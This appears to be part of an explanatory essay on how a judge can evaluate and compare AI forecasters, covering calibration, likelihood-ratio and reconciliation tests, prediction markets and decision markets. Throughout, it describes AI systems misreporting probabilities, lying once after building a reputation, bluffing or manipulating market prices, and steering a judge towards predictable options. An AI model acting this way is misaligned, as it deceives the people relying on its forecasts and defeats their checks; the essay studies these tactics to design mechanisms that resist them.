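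Misreports on individual claims can be very large. Jain and Perchet also describe a financial platform that knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5 or 95 per cent. The platform values a reputation for precision, but users spend more time on it when its forecasts are vague. Of the strategies that keep it calibrated, the best for the platform can be to report only 15 and 85 per cent. It then reports 85 per cent on one in nine of the days when the chance is 5 per cent.

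Oddly, the calibration test makes this kind of abuse harder for an ignorant system. If A knew only that half of the companies would file, it could stay calibrated by reporting 0.5 for every one, but the judge would never sign.

### What a rival adds

If B reports the true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for the same 100 companies, comparing the two sets of forecasts reveals A's scheme. Among the 80 companies that A rated at 0.55, about 70 per cent of those that B rated at 0.7 will file, compared with about 30 per cent of those that B rated at 0.3. A's figure of 0.55 was correct as an average for the 80 companies, but A concealed the difference between the two groups.

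Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) explain in *Comparative Testing of Experts* why this defeats the ignorant forecaster too. When a forecaster is tested alone, its uncertainty about which process generates the outcomes can't be distinguished from chance. If each company's probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, 0.5 is a correct forecast for someone who can't tell which. Once a rival can tell, 0.5 is no longer the best possible forecast.

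Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, turn this into a procedure called cross-calibration. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into at least five equal intervals, and each forecaster names an interval for every claim. The judge groups the claims by the pair of intervals the two forecasters named, then compares the share of each group that came true with both forecasts. If A says 40 per cent and B says 30 per cent for the same group, at least one of them must fail the test in the long run.

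The procedure resolves the earlier example in which A and B were both perfectly calibrated on 100 claims:

| A's forecast | B's forecast | Claims | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 40 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 | 20% |

A is right and B is wrong in both groups. In the long run, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes no matter what its rivals do. If such a forecaster is present, an ignorant one fails for all but a topologically small set of possible processes. However, the procedure needs a lot of data, because ten intervals give 100 possible pairs and the judge needs a reasonable number of claims in a group before its frequency means much.

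Al-Najjar and Weinstein use the data more efficiently, with a likelihood-ratio test. The judge multiplies together the probabilities that A gave to what actually happened, does the same for B, and picks the system with the larger product. For the 100 claims above, A's product is about 380,000 times B's. If one of the systems knows the true probabilities, as the test assumes, the judge will very probably pick it unless the other system's forecasts were close to those probabilities on all but a fixed number of claims. That number depends only on how certain the judge wants to be.

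A judge who picks the system with the larger product can reach a firm verdict on almost no evidence. Suppose A knows the true probabilities and B knows nothing but sees A's forecasts before giving its own. B copies A but raises its first forecast very slightly. If the event happens, B is ahead by a tiny factor and can copy A exactly from then on. If not, B raises the next forecast by a little more, enough to recover the loss, and so on until it is ahead. B will almost certainly end up with the larger product, and the judge will declare it the better forecaster.

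Kavaler and Smorodinsky avoid this problem by reporting how far ahead each system is. If *f* is A's product and *g* is B's, A's rank is *f*/(*f* + *g*) and B's is *g*/(*f* + *g*), so the copy and the original both get almost exactly 0.5. They derive the rule from three axioms:

- **Anonymity:** swapping the two forecasters' names swaps their ranks.
- **Error-free:** take any set of outcomes after which A's final rank is below some level ε, where ε is less than one half. A must have considered that set at most ε/(1 − ε) times as likely as B did. For a final rank below 0.1, that means at most one-ninth as likely. The same holds with A and B exchanged.
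- **Reasonable:** if B considers an event possible and A considers it sufficiently less likely, B must see some chance that the event will happen and earn B a correspondingly high rank.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that this rule is essentially unique. Another rule may approach the same final ranks at a different speed. But an anonymous and reasonable rule breaks the error-free condition if it has a positive chance, according to either forecaster, of reaching different final ranks. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test breaks that condition because it gives a full verdict on even a tiny lead. An earlier paper, *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017), shows that cross-calibration is error-free but not reasonable. If B calls an event impossible and it happens, but A and B agree about everything else, long-run frequencies don't reveal B's mistake.

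The judge can calculate these ranks without assuming that either forecaster is informed. The guarantee of finding an informed forecaster holds only if at least one of the two is informed. Even then, no rule can always identify the better forecaster, because the two may disagree about too few claims.

### How many outcomes the judge needs

Suppose that A gives 0.7 and B gives 0.4 to each of a series of independent claims, and that A's number is right. Each claim that comes true adds 0.560 to the natural logarithm of A's lead, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.693, the same amounts as the gaps between their log scores. The average gain per claim is

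0.7 × 0.560 − 0.3 × 0.693 = 0.184.

This average is the relative entropy of A's forecast with respect to B's. It equals the expected log-score penalty for a system that believes 0.7 and reports 0.4, and the same formula gives the average gain for any other pair of forecasts. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or 2.996, so the judge needs about 2.996/0.184 = 16 claims. The judge would also need about 16 if B's number were right instead.

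| Correct forecast | Rival's forecast | Average gain per claim | Claims needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.184 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0216 | 139 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.0056 | 532 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0413 | 73 |

For small gaps, the relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so if the gap is halved, the judge needs a record about four times as long. Claims on which the systems agree don't help the judge choose between them, so if A and B differ by 0.3 on only one claim in ten, the judge needs about 160 claims in total.

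These figures are based on averages, and luck matters a lot in short records. After 16 claims, A has a lead of 20 to 1 only if at least 12 came true, which happens 45 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of reaching that lead, the judge needs about 55 claims. The claims must also be independent, because 16 forecasts about companies that all cancel their share sales in the same market crash give little more evidence than one forecast.

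The judge can check the odds after every outcome and stop as soon as they reach 20 to 1. If A is right, the next outcome multiplies B's odds by 0.4/0.7 with probability 0.7 and by 0.6/0.3 with probability 0.3, which averages out to 1. B's odds therefore behave like the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets, and such a gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying their starting money by 20. The judge's chance of wrongly settling on B has the same limit, however many outcomes the judge checks.

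AI systems can answer hundreds of questions in a day, so a judge who chooses questions that resolve within a week can have a usable record of sixteen outcomes a week later.

### When neither system is right

The 5 per cent limit applies only if one of the two systems is right. If the true probability is about 0.55, A's 0.7 and B's 0.4 are about equally wrong, and neither gains on the other on average. One of them will still reach a lead of 20 to 1 by chance, after an average of between 25 and 30 claims. A judge who stops there will be very confident in a system that is no better than the other.

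A long record doesn't fix this. When the forecasts for the fair coin are 60 and 10 per cent, the system that forecasts 60 gains 0.49 per toss on average and leads by 20 to 1 after about six tosses. Further tosses push its rank towards 1, but its forecast remains ten points too high. The judge can catch this error by also checking the leader's calibration, since only about half of the tosses will come up heads. A leader that fails the check is definitely at fault, but one that passes may still be hiding information.

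Two ignorant forecasters can also both pass, a possibility Sandroni and Olszewski (2009) consider in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*. If A and B use the same random numbers to run Foster and Vohra's method, they give identical forecasts. The judge then has only one group for each forecast, and cross-calibration becomes the ordinary calibration test that an ignorant forecaster can pass. The likelihood ratio stays at 1, so the judge can't use either test to detect that A and B are ignorant.

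Feinberg and Stewart offer a partial defence. In a strict version of their test, neighbouring intervals don't share endpoints, so two forecasters can both pass only if they name the same interval on all but finitely many claims. If ignorant forecasters make their random choices independently, at most one will pass, except on a topologically small set of outcome sequences. However, the judge may fail an informed forecaster when the true probabilities lie very close to the edge of an interval. The defence also doesn't work against forecasters that coordinate their random choices, which two copies of the same model could easily do.

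### A reputation built for later misuse

A system can forecast honestly on a thousand minor questions and misreport on the one that matters. Suppose A has earned odds of 20 to 1 over B and then says 0.7 about the share filing, although it believes 0.4. If the company doesn't file, the outcome favours B by a factor of 2 and A's lead falls to 10 to 1. A can expect to regain its lead after about four more claims on which its probability is right and B's is off by 0.3. If the company does file, the misreport improves A's record.

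The record gives the share filing the same weight as any other claim, however much the contract is worth. A system planning only one important lie may not care about its reputation afterwards, and one that expects to be replaced soon has even less reason to care. The judge could count only claims with similar stakes, but there may be few of them. If the two systems gave forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 on each of five such claims, the typical odds would be only 2.5 to 1.

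The judge would do better to hide which question matters. It could ask about the share filing and about similar filings by fifty other companies, in the same words, without mentioning the contract. A would then have to misreport on many claims to be sure of misreporting on the right one, and its record would suffer as the outcomes of the others became known. This fails if A can work out from other information which company the judge cares about.

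### Correcting the systems where they disagree

The judge can also use the record to improve both A and B. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) starts with two models that can each give a probability for any case in a large population. The judge splits the cases where the models differ substantially into those where A's probability is higher and those where B's is higher. If such cases are common, at least one of these groups must be large. The judge then measures how often the event happened in that group.

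Suppose A and B have made forecasts for 1,000 past companies. In one group of 200, A's forecasts average 0.7 and B's average 0.4, and 90 of the companies (45 per cent) filed. Since the two averages are 0.3 apart, at least one must differ from the observed rate by 0.15 or more. A's average is off by 0.25, about seven times the standard error. B's is off by 0.05, which could easily be chance.

The judge subtracts 0.25 from A's forecast for every company in the group. This lowers A's average Brier penalty by 0.25², or 0.0625, within the group and by 0.0125 across all 1,000 companies. The judge then repeats the process with the next large disagreement. Every correction reduces one model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end, with the models nearly agreeing on nearly all cases. Roth and colleagues show that the amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated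 the models are. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes the models agree on the best action in each case.

If the disputed company belongs to the same group, the judge lowers A's 0.7 to 0.45 and leaves B's 0.4 unchanged. The two numbers are now similar, and at a price of 55 either one is a reason not to sign.

Roth and colleagues stress that agreement doesn't guarantee truth. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Every day might have a 50 per cent chance of rain, or God might have chosen the rainy days at random before the start of time, so that each day's chance is 0 or 100 per cent. No record of the weather can distinguish these two cases. If both models forecast 50 per cent, the process stops, even though a third forecaster might know which days God chose.

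The disputed company may also be one of the few cases on which the models still disagree at the end. Roth and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts, which is affordable because there are so few. In some settings, the decision-maker could instead use whichever forecast is more favourable to the person affected.

Reconciliation corrects errors that recur across many cases, whether they come from honest mistakes or habitual misreporting. It protects less against a system that can predict the correction. If A predicts that the judge will subtract 0.25, it can report 0.95 to get a final number of 0.7.

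## Letting the systems trade in a prediction market

So far, the judge has collected A's 0.7 and B's 0.4 separately. In a prediction market, the systems see each other's numbers and bet on their own. They trade a contract that pays 1 if the company files and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.7 amounts to a forecast of 70 per cent.

An ordinary market may fail with only two traders, because every buyer needs a seller and each system might take the other's willingness to bet as a sign that the other knows more. The economist Robin Hanson's solution is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts any trade. The judge covers the program's losses.

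### How the market pays its traders

In the market that Hanson (2007) describes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, anyone can replace the current forecast. The newcomer receives the log score of the new forecast and pays the log score of the old one. A trader who moves the price from *r* to *q* therefore earns

*b* ln(*q*/*r*) if the company files, and *b* ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)) if it does not,

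where the judge chooses *b* to set the size of the stakes. As with the zero-sum score, a system that will trade only once does best to move the price to the probability it believes.

Traders can do the same thing by buying shares. Suppose the program has sold *y* "yes" shares, which pay 1 if the company files, and *n* "no" shares, which pay 1 if it doesn't. The cost function is

*C*(*y*, *n*) = *b* ln(exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*)),

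and each trader pays the amount by which its purchase raises *C*. The price of the next yes share is the slope of *C*, or exp(*y*/*b*) divided by exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*).

Suppose *b* is 100 and the market opens at 0.5. To raise the price to 0.7, A buys 84.7 yes shares for 51.1. If the company files, the shares pay 84.7 and A makes 33.6, which is 100 ln(0.7/0.5). B then buys 125.3 no shares for 56.0, which lowers the price to 0.4.

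| | Company files | Company does not file |
|---|---|---|
| A moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 | +33.6 | −51.1 |
| B moves the price from 0.7 to 0.4 | −56.0 | +69.3 |
| Both traders together | −22.3 | +18.2 |

If each system believes its own number, A expects to make 8.2 and B expects to make 19.2. B expects more because A's trade moved the price further from B's belief.

The intermediate price of 0.7 doesn't affect the total. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers, gives the sponsor's loss as *b* times the logarithm of the ratio of the final price of the outcome that happened to its opening price, regardless of the trades in between. Here the judge gains 22.3 if the company files and loses 18.2 if it doesn't. The judge's loss is largest if the final price of the correct outcome is 1, when it is *b* ln 2, or 69.3. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the maximum loss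 as *b* ln *n* for *n* possible outcomes that all open at the same price.

The total the judge pays depends only on the last price, so ten traders receive no more than one would. For the same reason, traders who share their winnings can't raise the total by averaging their reports.

Hanson shows that the judge minimises its expected loss by opening the market at its own best guess. If that guess is the usual rate of 0.2, the expected loss is at most 50.0, although the judge could lose up to 160.9 if the company files.

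### Who sets the final price

The market price ended at 0.4 only because B traded last. In the opposite order, it would have ended at 0.7. If both systems could keep trading and neither changed its probability, they would push the price back and forth. Each round would add a bet between them, in which A wins 56.0 from B if there is a filing and B wins 69.3 from A otherwise. They would stop when one of them ran out of money or would not risk more. The judge can't interpret the final price without knowing why the trading stopped.

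The judge learns more from the last price if B has learned from A's trade. In an earlier example, both systems started from 0.2 and found independent evidence that took A to 0.7 and B to 0.4. Suppose the market opens at 0.2 and A moves it to 0.7. If B trusts A, it can work out the strength of A's evidence from the size of the move, add its own evidence and raise the price to 0.86. B expects to earn 7.2 from this trade. Given the combined evidence, it would expect to lose 38.6 by moving the price to 0.4.

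The market thus rewards B for combining the evidence, which the weak judge can't do itself. If B moves the price to 0.4 anyway, the judge at least knows that B saw A's number and wasn't persuaded by it.

AI systems can make simple inferences of this kind. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 1,772 markets under Hanson's rule, each with three AI agents holding private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question. In theory, fully rational traders would always reach the right answer. The median market's probability for the right answer was almost 1 at the two easier difficulty levels, 0.73 at the hard level and 0.5 at the hardest. The hardest level was a version of a logic puzzle in which each player must work out what the others have inferred from one another's behaviour.

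Three months later, in April 2026, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did better at the three easier levels but not at the hardest. At that level, prices were now near 0.5, whereas before they had strongly favored the wrong answer. This helps a judge, who can see that a market at 0.5 has reached no conclusion.

Adding traders would keep A or B from setting the final price, but the new traders need to know something about the question. Galanis cites a study of markets using the same rule, in which markets with a small minority of informed traders forecast better than markets with none. Prices can help an outsider even when they reflect only part of what the traders know. In laboratory markets run by Oprea, Porter and colleagues for *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, such prices significantly improved the forecasts of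 observers who had no other information.

### Misleading first and profiting later

A system that can trade more than once may gain by moving the price the wrong way, waiting for its rival to follow and then correcting the price. Whether this works depends on how the two systems' information is related, as Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues showed in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2009).

The systems' signals may be independent given the outcome. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a factory has made a batch of products from either good or poor materials, and each customer sees only whether their own product breaks. For someone who already knows the quality of the materials, learning that one product broke doesn't help predict whether another will. Chen and colleagues prove that if signals are independent in this way and informative, the only equilibrium is for traders to trade honestly at the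 first opportunity. The customers' observations partly substitute for one another, so a trader who waits will find some of its information already in the price.

In the opposite case, the signals are independent of each other and jointly determine the outcome, as votes determine an election. Such signals can be complements, worth more together than separately. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that the second trader can then exploit the combination, which gives the first trader a reason to bluff. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium here if someone trades more than once and every signal always matters.

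They illustrate bluffing with two coins, and the same numbers fit a share filing. Suppose the company will file only if its board approves and its auditors finish in time. These two events are independent, and each has a 50 per cent chance. A knows what the board decided, and B knows whether the auditors will finish. A trades first, then B, then A again. The market opens at 0.25 with *b* at 100.

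If the board has said no, A knows that the company won't file. It can honestly move the price to 0 and make 28.8. Or it can pretend that the board said yes by moving the price to 0.5, which loses 40.5. If the auditors will finish in time, B then raises the price, but only to 0.75 because A might be bluffing. A then moves the price to 0 and makes 138.6. The auditors finish in time in half of cases, so bluffing also makes 28.8 on average.

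In this equilibrium, A bluffs one time in three when it has bad news. If B trusted A completely, B would raise the price to 1, and A could make an unlimited profit by correcting the price.

Chen and colleagues allowed A only these two opening moves, but A does better by leaving the price at 0.25. If B infers nothing from this, B moves the price to 0.5 when the auditors will finish and to 0 when they won't. A then corrects the 0.5 and makes 34.7 on average. Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, prove that when signals are independent and always informative, each trader reveals its information only after everyone due to finish earlier has made their last trade.

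Every trader's last move is still honest, so in equilibrium the closing price contains all the information. Delay harms a judge who has to act before the market closes, or who doesn't know when it will close. Chen and colleagues show that if trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of trades.

AI systems trained on overlapping data may fit neither case, because their signals can be related both before and after the outcome is known. Gao and colleagues show that honest equilibria exist for some such signals, but give no general rule for which ones.

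The simplest defence is to let each system trade once, in an order the judge picks at random. With only one trade, a system can't profit by misleading the other and then correcting the price. Each system therefore moves the price to its honest estimate, and the judge can see both estimates.

If the judge wants several rounds, it can discount the gains and losses from later trades, which makes waiting less attractive. Chen and colleagues prove that, with this discounting, prices approach the fully informed price exponentially fast when there are two traders with independent signals. Closing the market at a random time also discourages waiting, but it may end trading before the price reflects the traders' information.

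The agents that Galanis tested had the motive for such strategies but carried them out badly. They could post public messages and keep private notes, and in 99 per cent of markets they held information back from the public ones. They became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where this would make sense only in round 9. Telling them to plan ahead made no difference to how well prices combined information. A judge shouldn't count on systems being this bad at strategy, because one that plans better could delay or bluff more effectively.

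### Traders with a stake in the price

A system may also trade at a loss to influence the judge. Suppose the right probability is 0.4 and A moves the price from 0.4 to 0.7 because it earns a commission if the judge signs the contract. With *b* at 100, A loses 19.2 on average, and anyone who moves the price back to 0.4 gains 19.2 on average, so other traders have an incentive to correct the price.

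Hanson and Oprea (2009) formalize this in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be near some target, and the other traders don't know what the target is. The target they expect on average has no effect on the price, because they allow for it. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it makes informed trading more profitable, so more traders become informed. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson goes further and predicts that a real-money market open to almost anyone will become more accurate as the number of rich manipulators known to be interested in it grows.

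A large field experiment gives less reason for confidence. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) studied 817 markets on Manifold, a website where traders used a play currency convertible into charitable donations. They randomly assigned each market to receive a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, a bet that lowered it by five, or no bet. They then tracked the price gap between the raised and lowered groups.

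| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Markets with more traders recovered faster. In the first week, markets with at least the median number of traders closed 33 per cent of the gap, compared with 17 per cent for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus recovered by 47 per cent and others by 23 per cent, although this difference was only weakly significant.

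Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets using a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. The average bet cost $15.72 and moved the price by four points. Prices again only partly recovered over the six days with complete data.

The experiment doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea's model, because that model assumes traders know a manipulator is present, while on Manifold a five-point move could easily have come from somebody with real information. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, prices don't recover at all if traders adopt the market price as their own belief. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a very large move would look less credible and so might not last. They also think a shock of a given size might last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to reverse and traders might assume it reflected better information.

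The judge's two-trader market is especially open to manipulation because B combines A's evidence with its own by learning from A's trades, so A can mislead B by trading dishonestly. Suppose A has no evidence and believes the probability is 0.2, but moves the price from 0.2 to 0.7. B, whose own evidence supports 0.4, assumes the trade is honest and raises the price to 0.86. A loses 53.4 on average, so the manipulation is worthwhile if A gains more than that from the judge's signature. A larger *b* increases A's loss, but it increases the judge's maximum loss in the same proportion.

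Rasooly and Rozzi's Metaculus result suggests giving B an outside estimate to compare with A's price. A public market on the same filing could supply one, but A might be able to trade there too. The investing app Public now lets its customers' AI agents trade on the prediction exchange Kalshi, according to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

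### When one system has more skill or money

If A is far more skilled than B and both know it, B should leave A's price alone. The market then pays A a proper score, just as it would if A traded alone. A still has a reason to be honest if it has no outside stake, but nobody checks its forecast. If B overrates itself, it will move the price away from A's better forecast and lose money on average. If B also trades last, the judge gets the worse forecast. A judge who already has a record of both systems' forecasts can avoid this by letting the more accurate system trade last.

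In Galanis's markets, agents built on more capable models earned more, but a given agent earned less when the group as a whole was more capable. More capable traders did little to improve the typical market, but they prevented some of the worst errors, in which the price settled near certainty on the wrong answer.

Profit in a public market is a poorer guide to forecasting skill, because it also depends on choosing what to trade and when. *Prediction Arena* (2026) has AI models trade on real exchanges, including Polymarket, where they must search the whole exchange for worthwhile bets. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replayed past markets and found that an agent using the small model GPT-4.1 nano traded heavily and lost more than an agent trading at random, mainly because the random agent traded little.

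A system with enough money can set the final price even if its opponent knows the right probability. Suppose that probability is 0.4 and B knows it, but A wants the price to stay at 0.7. A moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7, and B moves it down to 0.4, risking 56.0 each time. If B has 448 to spend, it can do this eight times before it runs out and A moves the price back to 0.7. A needs about 606 to outlast B and loses about 171 on average, most of it to B, but the judge still ends up with the wrong price.

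The judge can prevent this by running its own market and giving both systems the same budget. Suppose each system bets to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, a cautious strategy known as Kelly betting, and they trade only with each other at a single price. The price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by their money. The price is 0.55 with equal budgets and 0.67 if A has nine times as much money as B.

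Once the outcome is known, the ratio of the winner's money to the loser's has grown by a factor equal to the likelihood ratio, 1.75 or 2. If the judge lets winnings carry over from one claim to the next, each system's budget reflects its past accuracy, and the price moves towards the probabilities given by the system that has forecast better. This works only if nobody can top up a losing system's budget.

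## When the judge's decision affects the outcome

So far, the judge's decision has not affected whether the company files. A judge who refuses the contract can still see on 15 March what it would have paid, and so can score the advice it ignored. This stops working in the setting *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes, where the judge follows the advice mechanically and sees only the result of the action it took.

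Suppose the judge now runs the company's finances, wants the company to file by 15 March, and must hire one of two law firms to prepare the papers. The judge asks for two conditional claims: the chance of filing by that date if it hires Firm 1, and the chance if it hires Firm 2. It can never score the forecast for the firm it doesn't hire.

This gives an AI system a new way to improve its score. Part of its expected penalty comes from the event's own uncertainty, which the system couldn't change while the event was fixed. Now it can lower that part by steering the judge towards the firm whose result is easier to predict.

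Othman and Sandholm gave the standard example in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In the law-firm version, the chance of filing is 0.5 with Firm 1 and 0.25 with Firm 2. One system knows both probabilities, and the judge hires whichever firm has the higher forecast.

| Report for Firm 1 and Firm 2 | Firm hired | Chance of filing | Expected log score | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
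| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | Firm 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | Firm 2 | 0.25 | −0.56 | 0.19 |

The lie halves the judge's chance of success and improves the system's score under either rule. The judge also can't detect the lie from the system's record, because the judge can check only the forecast for Firm 2, which is accurate.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this for a judge who always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the judge doesn't have to say which ones it wants. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that if there are no limits on how the judge may react to forecasts, an ordinary scoring rule can reward a false forecast even for the option the judge takes.

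Prediction markets have a related problem because they pay traders for improving a price. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives the first a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and the second 80 per cent. A trader believes the right figures are 70 and 80, so it can profit only if the manager hires the first developer. It pushes the second developer's price below 70 per cent. The manager then hires the first developer and cancels all bets on the second, so the trader loses nothing on its false bet.

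### Choosing partly at random, or paying for results

Chen and colleagues restore the incentive to be honest by having the judge choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the judge hires the firm with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other firm 10 per cent of the time. When the judge makes the unlikely hire, the score is multiplied by ten. The division cancels out each firm's chance of being hired, so a system's expected score is the sum of its expected scores on both firms, whichever firm its report makes more likely to be hired. Under the log score, the expected score in the example above is −1.26 for an honest report and −1.48 for a report of 0.2 for Firm 1.

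They prove that a judge can make honesty strictly best in a decision market only if every action has some chance of being taken. In the example, meeting this condition lowers the chance of filing from 50 to 47.5 per cent. The judge could hire the worse firm only 1 per cent of the time, but would then have to multiply that firm's scores by 100. As the probability of hiring the worse firm approaches zero, the judge's worst-case loss grows without limit.

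The judge's promise must also be believable. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who promises to hire the slower developer if a dice roll requires it is "simply not credible". If one of the options were dangerous, such a promise would also be reckless.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the lottery by scoring forecasts of something the judge can observe for every option. The manager might give both developers the same test task and pay for forecasts of the results. These forecasts help the manager choose only to the extent that results on the test predict performance on the job.

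If the judge can put a value on each outcome, it can base the reward on the outcome instead. Suppose it gives a single system a reward of 100 if the company files, plus an accuracy bonus of 20 × (1 − Brier penalty) on the forecast for the firm it hires. In the example, the system earns an average of 50 + 15 = 65 if it is honest and 25 + 16.25 = 41.25 if it lies. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works when the bonus is smaller than the gap in value between any two options, so the judge needs some idea of that gap.

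This may be enough for a judge who only wants the company to file. The problem is harder when the judge cares about many things and can't reduce them to a formula. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the symmetric score and adds a second system.

### Hudson's zero-sum method

Hudson applies the zero-sum score to the forecasts for the option the judge takes. The judge follows an unusual rule, counting only the most favourable forecast for each option and then taking the option that looks best.

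Suppose A says the probability of filing is 0.7 with Firm 1 and B says it is 0.4, while both say 0.5 for Firm 2. A judge who believed B would hire Firm 2 and never learn who was right about Firm 1. Under Hudson's rule, the judge hires Firm 1 because of A's 0.7. If the payment is 100 times the difference in Brier scores, A gains 9 from B on average if the true probability is 0.7 and loses 9 on average if it is 0.4. So A has no reason to promote a firm it doesn't believe in.

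Hudson proves that when both systems know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the judge takes the best option and both systems' forecasts for that option are correct. The chances of 0.5 and 0.25 can illustrate the proof's three steps.

A system that tells the truth about every option never has a negative expected score, because under a proper scoring rule no rival's report can have a higher expected score than the truth. The systems' scores sum to zero, so in equilibrium each system's expected score is exactly zero.

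Second, if one system overstates a bad option, the other can gain by reporting the true probability. If A says 0.6 for Firm 2, the judge hires Firm 2. The judge counts only the higher number, so B can report the true 0.25 without changing the hire, and B then expects to gain 12.25.

Third, the systems can't both hide the good option. If both report 0.2 for Firm 1, the judge hires Firm 2 and both score zero. Either system could then gain 9 by reporting 0.5 instead, which would get Firm 1 hired.

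An AI no longer gains by making the result more predictable, because doing so helps its rival just as much. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scores, only this zero-sum kind can work for every set of preferences the judge might have.

The guarantee is weaker for the firm the judge doesn't hire. A system gains nothing by lying about that firm, but it also loses nothing unless the lie is so large that a rival can exploit it. Suppose A reports 0 for Firm 2. B can report just over 0.5 to get Firm 2 hired. Under the log score, A then faces an infinite loss if the company files. Under the Brier score, B has no reason to expose the lie, because B's forecast is then slightly further from 0.25 than A's.

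A judge could make honesty the strictly best strategy for both firms by always choosing an option on which the systems disagree. But the slightest error by either system would then decide the hire, so the rule is useless for a real dispute.

### Averaging the forecasts

Hudson shows that a judge with two systems can average their forecasts for each option, rather than ignore the less favourable one, provided the judge's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. Anyone maximising an expected value meets this condition.

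Averaging can fail with three systems. Suppose the true chances are 0.9 with Firm 1 and 0.6 with Firm 2, but all three systems report 0.05 for Firm 1 and 0.6 for Firm 2. If one system switches to the most extreme reports possible, 1 for Firm 1 and 0 for Firm 2, the averages become 0.37 and 0.40. The judge still hires Firm 2, so no system can gain by changing its reports alone. Two systems acting together could change the hire and gain from it.

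Both versions also work when there are many options. The judge can split the options in half, ask which half would lead to the better result, and repeat with that half. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

### Experiments in an artificial environment

Hudson tested the method with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated judge with random preferences was more likely to choose options with better forecasts. Training let models gain from influencing that choice.

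Models trained on an ordinary score became the most accurate on the options the judge chose, because they steered the judge towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the judge's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy across all options and the judge's results both kept rising, and the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

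In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the judge. One version of zero-sum training scored a model against an identical copy of its own forecast. Another randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts. The second version removed manipulation faster and more completely than training in which forecasts couldn't affect the choice, but its advantage over the identical-copy version was not statistically significant.

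These experiments don't test the theorem's main claim, which is about a judge who always takes the best-looking option. The simulated judge chose partly at random, and in the main runs every option had some chance of being chosen. The two forecasts also came from one model, so they differed because of noise rather than different information.

### When the systems know different things

The theorem assumes that A and B both know the true probabilities. They would then rarely disagree, so the theorem leaves out the case the judge cares about most, which is when they do. Hudson lists the case where A and B have different information as an open problem, and a small example shows how much can go wrong there.

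| | A's belief (correct) | B's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of filing with Firm 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chance of filing with Firm 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If both are honest, the judge hires Firm 1 because of A's 0.7, and A expects to gain 9. But if A reports 0.5 for Firm 1 and its honest 0.2 for Firm 2, the judge hires Firm 2 because of B's mistaken 0.6, and A expects to gain 16. The company's chance of filing then falls from 0.7 to 0.2. A gains more when the judge hires the firm that B is more wrong about, so it understates Firm 1's chance and lets the judge follow B's error. Averaging the two reports doesn't help, since A can get the same result by reporting anything below 0.4 for Firm 1.

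Using two copies of one model makes their information more alike, but the copies also share mistakes.

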